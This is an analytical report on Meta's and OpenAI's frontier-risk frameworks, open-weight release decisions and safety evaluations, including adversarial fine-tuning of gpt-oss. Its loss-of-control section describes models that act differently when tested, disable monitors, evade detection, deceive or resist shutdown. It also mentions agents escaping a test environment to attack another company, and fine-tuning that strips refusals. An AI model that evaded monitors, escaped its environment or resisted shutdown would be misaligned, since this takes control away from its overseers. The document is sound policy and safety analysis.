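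Meta also had Llama attempt a ransomware attack on its own, running the 70-billion-parameter model 20 times and the largest model 23 times. Both models found open ports on the target machine but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. Wan and colleagues warned that people who fine-tuned the model, or built better software around it, might be more successful, so OpenAI's point about fine-tuning applies here too.

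### From an outcome to a risk level

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk. Meta (2025) did so on 3 February 2025 in its Frontier AI Framework, shortly before the next summit in France. The method has five steps, which are easiest to follow with one of Meta's own examples:

1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome, in this case that people with low or moderate skill obtain known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact.
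2. It describes threat scenarios, the causal paths by which a model could help bring the outcome about. In one of them, a small group learns enough to carry out complex chemical and biological work.
3. It lists the capabilities a model would need for that scenario. These include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert.
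4. It tests the model for those capabilities. If the model does well, Meta investigates further, perhaps with an uplift study.
5. It assigns the model a risk level, which determines whether Meta may release it.

Meta included only catastrophic outcomes that met four criteria. Each outcome needed a plausible causal path that Meta could simulate, and the harm had to be devastating in scale, immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it with existing tools and resources. These criteria kept the list short and testable, but they excluded harms that build up gradually. The "net new" criterion also added a comparison with existing technology to what otherwise looks like a test of absolute danger.

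Meta listed six outcomes, three biological and three cyber. Besides the example above, the biological outcomes were skilled groups producing weapons as harmful as the worst known agents, and skilled groups developing high-impact weapons with new properties. The cyber outcomes were a fully automated break-in at a large organisation with excellent security, the automated discovery and exploitation of serious flaws in popular software before defenders could fix them, and widespread economic damage from automated fraud and scams.

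Meta defined three risk levels. A moderate-risk model would not significantly help anyone carry out a threat scenario, and Meta would release it. A high-risk model would help significantly but would not be enough to carry out a scenario. Meta would not release it, and would try to reduce the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario in a way Meta could not mitigate, and Meta would stop developing it.

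If a model appeared to reach the critical level, Meta would pause, though not necessarily for good. It would check whether another barrier could still prevent the scenario from leading to catastrophe. If it found one, it could add that barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and move the model down to high. This is reasonable if the barrier is real, but it allowed Meta to revise the test after seeing the result.

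Meta set no numerical limits for these levels. It considered the science of evaluation too immature to measure uplift definitively, so experts would weigh the evidence and senior leaders would make the final decision.

### What "uniquely enable" leaves out

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. It added that a model reaches the critical level only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model.

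Suppose that Llama and a competitor's open-weight model could each guide an amateur through making the same toxin. Neither model would uniquely enable the attack, because the amateur could use the other one. Both companies could therefore release a dangerous model and correctly claim that it was not essential to the attack.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, raised this problem when the framework came out. It asked whether a model would count if another model could do the same thing, or if a small group of experts could design the weapon without AI. Meta's definition settles the first question, but not in a reassuring way.

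The standard of uniquely enabling a catastrophic outcome mattered less for open weights than its prominence in the framework suggests, because Meta had also committed not to release high-risk models. A model could be high-risk if it provided significant uplift toward such an outcome, even if it didn't uniquely enable it. Under that rule, Meta should have withheld a version of Llama that gave amateurs substantial help with a toxin. But the uplift was difficult to measure because Meta allowed the control group in an uplift study to use existing AI models. If a competitor's model was already available, Llama might appear to add nothing.

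Meta's reasoning from threat scenarios to catastrophic outcomes also has a gap. Meta described each scenario as an essential part of the path to an outcome, and inferred that a model that could not uniquely enable the scenario could not be used to bring about the outcome. This follows only if every path to the outcome passes through that scenario. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta described the scenarios as "potentially sufficient" for the outcome, which leaves open the possibility of other paths. Meta also confused being indispensable with being useful, since an attacker could cause a catastrophe with Llama even if another model would have worked as well.

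Meta conceded part of this a year later, writing that it could not claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. The method can therefore show only that a model is unlikely to cause the catastrophes Meta has thought of, by the routes it has thought of. That is still useful evidence, particularly if outside experts help identify those catastrophes and routes.

### What Meta published about Llama 4

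Llama 4 was Meta's first major open-weight release after the framework. The *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* model card, dated 5 April 2025, covers both models in the release, Scout and Maverick. In a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta said it conducted regular red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers with adversarial prompts, and used what it learned to improve its benchmarks and safety training. It gave extra attention to three "critical risk areas": child safety, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials.

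These areas only partly match the framework, whose catastrophic outcomes do not include child safety or radiological, nuclear or conventional explosive attacks. Adversarial prompting mainly tests the released version, not what Llama 4 could do after someone had trained it to cause harm.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to share relevant information through documents such as model cards and research papers, but not to disclose the risk level it assigned to each model or the test results behind the decision. It is unclear whether the framework applied to Llama 4. In the introduction, Meta wrote that the framework covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but in the glossary it defined frontier AI as models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, Meta could have released a model slightly behind its best competitors without applying the framework.

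Meta also did not disclose how it processed Llama 4's training data, what subjects the data covered or where any synthetic data came from, according to the *Meta Transparency Report* by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much hazardous biology Meta removed from the data, if any.

### The 2026 revision

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the five-step method and the three risk levels but changes what puts a model at each level and what Meta does about it. In a blog post the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", but the change log at the end of the framework only partly supports that description.

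| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Stop development** | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Develop with mitigations** |
| High | Would provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario. **Do not release** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. **Deploy with mitigations** |
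| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | Would not provide significant uplift. **Release** | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. **Deploy** |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in that outcome. This standard is harder for Meta to meet than the old one. In the toxin example, both Llama and its competitor could be material factors, so Meta could no longer clear Llama merely because an attacker had an alternative.

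The change log presents this as the new main standard for both the high and critical levels. But the earlier framework already required only significant uplift at the high level, and it is hard to say whether a model can provide that without also being a material factor. The standard therefore tightened most clearly at the critical level. For open weights, the question is usually whether a model is moderate or high, so the change is probably smaller than the new wording suggests.

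The required measures became looser, at least by default. Meta no longer begins by stopping development or ruling out release. It may proceed once it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to the moderate level. This change is smaller than it appears, because the 2025 framework also required Meta to mitigate high-risk models and allowed it to resume developing critical ones once it found adequate mitigations. The rules on access to the models loosened most clearly. Meta used to restrict critical models to a small number of experts and high-risk models to a core research team, but it now requires only "heightened access controls" and security protections for both.

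The "deploy with mitigations" option is most useful for models that Meta hosts, such as Muse Spark. For an open-weight release, Meta has to assume that adversaries can keep training the model, and must show that its safeguards would withstand this. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, hardly any high-risk model could meet that requirement. Although Meta has removed the words "do not release", a high risk rating should still usually lead it to keep the weights private.

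Meta also changed how it tests models whose weights it might publish, which is the most important improvement for open releases. In 2025 it promised to account for tools and software that an attacker might add to a model, but it mentioned fine-tuning only as a way to make the model safer. Under the 2026 framework, if Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it will train the model in the relevant dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities. OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss eight months earlier.

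Meta has not said how much data or computing power it will use for this training, and using too little would produce too low an estimate of the model's abilities. Its plans for the tests themselves do include some good practice. Meta will give the model suitable tools and a generous amount of text to work with, and will read the transcripts to check whether the model failed for some trivial reason that an attacker could fix.

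The new definition of frontier AI also closes most of the gap that might have excluded Llama 4. It covers a model likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than Meta's existing models, even if competitors' models are more capable still. It also covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, though this test alone would not have covered Llama 4 Scout. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Scout has 17 billion active parameters and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, about 1/25 of the threshold.

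### The 75% rule for hacking tests

Meta's 2026 framework includes a numerical rule for cybersecurity. Meta first gives the model simple capture-the-flag challenges, with one target, few defences and only a few steps to a solution. If the model scores below 75% "pass@10" in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not have to test it further.

Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k independent attempts. If it has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, it has probability 1 − p of failing, and the chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

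pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate of p per attempt corresponds to 75% at k = 10 when 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75. Solving for p, 1 − p is the tenth root of 0.25, or about 0.871, so p ≈ 0.129. A model can therefore reach the threshold even if it fails a challenge on roughly seven attempts out of eight.

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
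|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 13% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that every challenge in a category is equally hard for the model. If some are harder than others, the model needs a higher average success rate to score 75%, so 13% is the lowest average that could trigger the rule. In the extreme case, the model solves three-quarters of the challenges every time and never solves the rest, which makes its average 75%.

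Meta would rate a model moderate or lower if it scored 60% pass@10 on web security, 50% on cryptography and 70% on analysing unfamiliar programs. If only the cryptography score changed, rising to 80%, Meta would provisionally rate the model high and delay deployment until it had run harder tests. Strength in one speciality is enough to prompt those tests, which is an advantage over Google's use of general ability to decide whether Gemma needs closer examination.

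This makes the first stage of testing fairly cautious, which is necessary for open weights because a person running Llama on their own computer can try as many times as they like without Meta noticing. Even ten attempts may be too few to represent that person. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would score only 40% over ten attempts and pass comfortably, but someone who ran it a hundred times would almost certainly get a solution. Repetition works less well against a real company than on a puzzle, because the company's defenders may notice the failed attempts.

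The rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. For a product or API, Meta tests the model with extra tools and software. For open weights, it must also fine-tune the model to see whether it improves. The same model could therefore be rated moderate if Meta hosts it but high if Meta releases the weights.

Reaching the final high rating is much harder. Meta's example for network attacks is a model that completes at least one realistic attack on a corporate network, from first access to final objective, within ten attempts and without triggering any alerts. Its example for software flaws is working code for an AI agent that exploits a critical weakness in popular software, serious enough that it could plausibly cause widespread casualties or major financial loss. Meta describes these and the 75% rule as examples, so it can use other tests.

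### How far the revision answers the criticisms

The 2025 framework set a very high threshold for cyber outcomes. Meta was concerned with fully automated attacks on organisations that had installed every security update and followed the best current practice. Many hospitals, town councils and small firms have much weaker defences, and a model that could break into all of them might still not have met the threshold.

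Meta answered much of this objection in 2026. The target now needs only the security typical of its kind, and the model no longer has to automate the whole attack. But Meta also added a requirement that the attack cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which the original outcomes for network break-ins and software flaws did not include. The standard used in testing may also still be higher than the one in the definition, because Meta's example of a high-risk result is still an undetected attack on an entire corporate network.

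Another objection was that the 2025 framework described mitigations only vaguely. Meta gave four examples: fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, blocking users under sanctions or in certain countries, and releasing a model in stages. Most of these depend on controlling who uses the model, and Meta gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

The 2026 text gives a more specific example for biological weapons, based on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that would otherwise be too risky must respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta may raise these figures for more dangerous models. Still, a model could meet the example standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the adversarial requests, which seems lenient for a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The figures also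 offer little reassurance about open weights, since they measure only refusals.

The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta considered only misuse by people, even though experts expected more autonomous AI agents to spread in 2025. Meta has now added a third risk area, loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain that ability.

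Here Meta departed from its usual method by naming two failures that could lead to many different catastrophes, rather than naming a final catastrophe. In the first, developers can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deploying it, either because AI research is moving too fast or because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the second, they can no longer monitor a running model, because it disables the monitors or learns to avoid detection. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This is a sensible way to handle a danger that nobody can describe in detail, but it weakens the claim that all of Meta's thresholds are based on defined outcomes.

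The tests again have two stages. Meta first looks for early warning signs, such as whether a model can consistently complete, on its own, software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a hidden side task without spoiling its main one. It then tests whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer or evade realistic monitoring. Meta also measures the model's tendencies, such as how often it deceives people, because a model may be able to do something harmful without being likely to do it.

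Loss of control is awkward to apply to open-weight models because Meta cannot monitor or shut down downloaded copies, however they behave. Meta's tests can indicate whether a downloaded model might resist the person running it, but Meta cannot ensure that this person has installed any monitors.

The 2026 framework fairly clearly addresses another point raised by the Center for AI Policy. The first stage of testing originally looked for "all" the capabilities that a threat scenario required, so it might have missed a model that helped with one crucial step. Now a high score in a single category of hacking challenges, or a single warning sign for loss of control, is enough to trigger more tests. The harder cyber tests also check whether a model can automate any one step that currently holds attackers back.

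The group's final objection was that Meta enforced its own rules. Meta has since named the people responsible, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, and promised to protect employees who report violations. It has also committed to publish a preparedness report for each new frontier model, with test results and the reasons for its decision, and to update the report if it later makes a closed model open. Outsiders will have much more to examine than they did for Llama 4. But Meta promises the report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", not before it, so by the time a reader finds a serious mistake in the report for an open-weight model, people may already have downloaded the weights.

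## Meta's changing stance on openness, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Meta published the weights of its best model. By April 2026 it was withholding the weights of its best model, and by October it was publishing an older model while selling access to a stronger one. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained some of these steps in public letters. His arguments can lead to different decisions from Meta's frameworks, because he discusses openness in general and the frameworks cover one model at a time.

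### Openness as a safety measure

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, alongside Llama 3.1. The blog Intelligibberish quotes his claim that open-source AI was the best way to create "the greatest economic opportunity and security for everyone". He argued that open models would cause fewer accidents because many outsiders could examine them and find faults. On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies could use their much greater computing power to keep small groups of bad actors in check.

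The argument about accidents is based on experience with open-source software, which applies only partly to model weights. Researchers learn a good deal from having the weights, but nobody can read billions of them the way a programmer reads source code to find a bug and release a fix. The argument about misuse depends on defending being roughly as easy as attacking when both sides have similar tools, which is more plausible for computer networks than for disease.

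Zuckerberg also gave a commercial reason. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little.

Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that helps each person pursue their own goals. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source", but that a free society should still empower people as much as possible. He now weighed openness against the risks, whereas in 2024 he had presented it as a way to reduce them. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back open source.

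### The closed release of Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first model from a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. People could use Muse Spark in Meta AI, the company's assistant, but could not download it. Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* twenty days later.

Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower risk for cybersecurity and loss of control. As a precaution, it rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta's tests had not shown that the model would help someone build a weapon, but they could not rule out that public deployment would materially contribute to one of the framework's threat scenarios.

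Some of the tests covered general scientific skill, such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. Others covered "bottlenecks", the obstacles that usually stop a would-be attacker. On the bottleneck tests, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-source models it did not name. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best of the three. That same model beat Muse Spark on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and tied with it at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Overall, an existing open model was about as capable on these tests as the one Meta rated high.

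Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter persistent malicious users, and monitored behaviour over longer periods for signs of a potential attacker. With these safeguards in place, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". Muse Spark responded safely to 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and to 99.4% in a similar test on chemical agents.

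Meta ran those refusal tests on the deployed system, including any protections around the model. It found Muse Spark less robust when an automated attacker could adapt its approach over a long conversation. In a test of general content violations, such attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The lower rating applies only to Muse Spark's deployment "within Meta AI". It would not cover downloaded copies, which would run without Meta's detection and monitoring. That is a good safety reason to withhold the weights, but the rating alone does not prove that safety was Meta's motive.

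In its 9 July evaluation report on the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. It added safeguards that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk in every area to moderate or lower, then released the model, again as a hosted service.

### The August 2026 case for openness

A month later Meta returned to open weights. On 10 August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the company had released Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks. Alongside the news, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg of more than 6,000 words.

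In it, he returned to the balance of power, which he called "the foundation of safety". He argued that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, and it is safer to give everyone a powerful one. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now.

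Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, they could find and fix weaknesses first. He cited companies such as Hugging Face that had used open models to patch vulnerabilities after recent security incidents. OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. Open weights helped the company's defenders, although the attack did not depend on them.

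One incident can't establish that defenders usually have the advantage over attackers. Many hospitals and small firms install security updates late, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't updated. Zuckerberg's essay partly addresses this by proposing that leading AI companies help the government secure critical infrastructure and share unfinished models with it so that its engineers can start work early. These are sensible measures for a dangerous transition, but a company that publishes weights during it exposes everyone, including organizations that update late.

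Zuckerberg called for humility about biological and chemical weapons because there were few precedents. He noted that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there was little money in it. That record is useful evidence about how many people want to carry out such attacks. But attacks may also have been rare because the work is difficult, and an AI model that can correct failed experiments would make it easier.

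The essay makes a stronger case for wide access to AI than for open weights. Meta could give billions of people a capable assistant through a free app, as Zuckerberg also promised, and still keep its filters and its ability to close accounts. To justify publishing the weights, he also has to argue that people are safer when no company can restrict what they do with a model. He made a version of that argument when he warned that restrictions on capabilities lead to centralised power with too few checks.

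Meta also said it would give its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. This partly answers the complaint that Meta enforces its own rules. But approving the criteria is different from deciding whether a particular model meets them, which is usually the harder decision for open weights.

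### How Muse Glimmer received its ratings

Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark, meaning it trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. Meta said in the Hugging Face model card that Glimmer was not "Frontier AI" under its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's safety team assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

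Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. The table gives the scores from the full card on Hugging Face and Muse Spark's scores from the Muse Spark report. The card refers readers to that report for the method. Kimi K3 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Muse Spark, before safeguards | Kimi K3 |
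|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was roughly level with other models of its size and weaker than larger open models, so it was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is Google's below-frontier argument, supported by scores. Meta also ran the bottleneck tests on Glimmer and reported a rating of moderate or lower, but gave no scores for them.

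Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0. Muse Spark had been rated moderate or lower in both, and Glimmer was "broadly weaker", so Meta reasoned that Glimmer should be moderate or lower too. The inference is fairly strong for cybersecurity. Meta had cleared Muse Spark mainly because its hacking ability fell well short of what the threat scenarios required, and counted refusals and monitoring as extra protection. Muse Spark solved none of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attack scenarios.

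This argument is weaker for loss of control. Meta's assessment of Muse Spark covered the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, including how often it deceived people or resisted being shut down in controlled tests. A less capable model is not necessarily better behaved, and distillation may not copy a larger model's behaviour exactly, so Meta would have to test Glimmer itself.

Because Glimmer falls outside the definition of frontier AI, Meta was exempt from the April framework's requirement to test a model by fine-tuning it for harm before publishing its weights. The card on Hugging Face reports no such test. Meta based the exclusion on a comparison with Muse Spark, whose weights nobody outside the company could download in August. An attacker choosing a model to fine-tune could not have picked Muse Spark, so the comparison with Kimi K3 is much better evidence that Glimmer adds little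 to what attackers could already do.

### The release of Muse Spark's weights

Meta took about two months to publish the larger model. On 2 September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company still planned to release the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about the new version 1.3. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* also reported the release.

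This was almost certainly the promised model. Meta did not give a version number in the text of its announcement, but the accompanying image's file name includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, also said the model was based on version 1.2, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The published weights differ from the hosted ones because Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training.

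The model is far too large for an ordinary laptop, but Meta optimised it to run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each, so a small group could run it privately. Fine-tuning it would take much more hardware, which people can rent.

### The commercial reasons

Meta's business had changed since 2024, when Zuckerberg could say that selling access to models was not how the company made money. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced the launch of a stronger family of models through the company's paid API on 12 October 2026, three days before Meta published Muse Spark Open. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reported that Muse Wonder would be closed, with the best versions sold directly to businesses. Publishing Muse Wonder's weights would give competitors a product Meta now wants to sell.

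Meta also has commercial reasons to publish weaker models. eWeek described growing pressure from Chinese open-weight developers and reported that Zuckerberg wanted the United States to reduce barriers to data use and distillation so that American open models could compete. Muse Spark Open gives developers a reason to build on Meta's technology, and its licence protects some of Meta's revenue. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can offer the model through an API. The Apache licence on Glimmer has no such condition.

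Meta now keeps its strongest model closed and publishes an older or smaller one. Safety and commerce are both reasons to do this, so it is hard to tell from the releases which mattered more. In its own account of Muse Spark Open, Meta emphasised people's freedom to run advanced models wherever they like and the value of open weights for safety research. The explanation that Meta was protecting its competitive position and revenue comes mostly from press reports and the licence.

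### Whether Meta can publish a "high risk" model

Meta rated the original Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Under the April framework, Meta could publish the model only after reducing that risk to moderate with safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

The argument against release is that refusal training would be the main safeguard left in a downloaded copy, and Meta cannot count on it because attackers could remove it by fine-tuning. They would then have roughly the model Meta tested before adding safeguards, which it rated high risk, or a more dangerous one if fine-tuning also taught it new skills. Raising the BioTIER score from 98% to 99.9% would not change this.

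A defender of release could argue that further evidence might lower Muse Spark's rating. Meta rated the model high because it could not rule out a material contribution. To test for one, Meta could fine-tune the model for harm and give it to novices in an uplift study. If they did no better than people using existing tools, the model would qualify as moderate even without safeguards, and Meta could publish it.

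The defender could also use Kimi K3, which anyone can download and which outscored Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the table. Withholding Muse Spark does little to stop an attacker who can use Kimi K3 instead. Meta accepted this kind of reasoning when it cleared Glimmer partly because larger open models were more capable.

Another defence is that few attackers with low or moderate skill, the kind involved in one of Meta's catastrophic outcomes, could fine-tune a model as large as Muse Spark Open. Meta might also protect the weights in ways that are harder to undo, such as removing hazardous material from the training data.

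The last two points are the weakest. Novices can download a copy that someone more skilled has already modified. Meta says it filtered Muse Spark's pre-training data, but the model was still rated high. Meta would therefore have to filter much more thoroughly or show that some other protection survives fine-tuning.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is more persuasive, but it fits poorly with the standard Meta adopted in April, because under that standard Kimi K3 and Muse Spark could both be material factors in the same attack. To clear Muse Spark using this comparison, Meta would have to judge what the model adds to what people can already do, which would bring back much of the weakness in its old "uniquely enable" standard.

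The most natural reading of the April rules, then, is that before Meta publishes a high-risk model, it must show that the risk would stay moderate even if a capable attacker tried to train away the model's refusals. Meta could show this with an uplift study that uses a version of the model fine-tuned for harm. It could also use a safeguard that withstands serious attempts to remove it, though nobody has yet built one that reliably does.

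Meta made its release decision on Muse Spark Open under the newly named Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It reported that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that its tests showed strong safeguards. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta said it added safety training because people can modify open-weight models and deploy them independently. Such training may do very little against someone who deliberately modifies the model.

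In the announcement, Meta did not disclose the model's rating before safeguards or how a version fine-tuned for harm performed. Both matter because Meta had been unable to rule out high risk in two areas for version 1.1, and version 1.2 is unlikely to be less capable. Meta made the weights available to download that day, referred readers to the model card for detailed results, and said a full evaluation report would be available "soon".

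## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after adversarial fine-tuning

On 5 August 2025, the day it released the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI published results showing how gpt-oss performed after being fine-tuned to be harmful. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Meta did not disclose such results when it announced Muse Spark Open.

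OpenAI wanted to know whether a capable attacker could train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches High if it enables novices to create a known biological threat they could not have created without it.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called their method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). In MFT, a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, then tests it before deciding whether to publish the weights. The researchers kept the tuned models private and described the training only in outline, because they judged that an outline would give attackers little help.

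### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget is generous for fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the whole training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. This attacker mainly lacks the expertise and data of a leading laboratory. A hostile state that could build its own model falls outside the assumption, but it would also have less need of gpt-oss.

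OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices. Few novices could carry out this training themselves, so the worry is that a skilled group could modify gpt-oss and pass the copy on to them.

OpenAI trained the model in two ways. It first trained a version to stop refusing unsafe requests. The refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly 0%, while the model's general abilities stayed about the same, so OpenAI's refusal training would not stop an attacker who fine-tuned the model this way. OpenAI then trained the model to be as capable as possible in each dangerous field. For biology, it trained the model on specialist material and had it practise searching the web. For cybersecurity, it had the model practise capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) on a computer with standard security tools.

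OpenAI also tracks a third area, AI self-improvement, but did not adversarially fine-tune gpt-oss for it. A model has High capability in this area if it would be as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career research engineer. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from that level and that more fine-tuning would add little, because OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research tasks.

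The published scores partly support this. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini, two of its hosted models, scored highest on all its self-improvement benchmarks. But gpt-oss came within two percentage points of o4-mini at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff. OpenAI tested the effect of further training on biology and cybersecurity but not on self-improvement, so its claim that such training would make little difference there is a judgment.

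### The comparison models

A score on a biology test means little alone, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other models and, where they could, with human experts. The most important comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. For the hacking tests, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

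OpenAI also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. To estimate what DeepSeek's model could do with web access, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to run on that model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not these competitors, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them.

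### Results in biology

OpenAI used four internal biology tests. Most contain ordinary laboratory questions, because the skills for fixing a failed experiment are useful both in legitimate research and in making weapons. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, helped write two of the tests.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with open models |
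|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
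| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure that a scientist has used | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower | Higher, by a statistically significant margin |

The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to matter, and OpenAI measured it on a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, OpenAI reported results for the released version, and o3 came first on this test too.

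The models did well on questions that test knowledge and badly on practical troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. OpenAI wrote a second test, TroubleshootingBench, for this study, using 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. It was harder than ProtocolQA for both the models and the experts, and no model reached the expert score.

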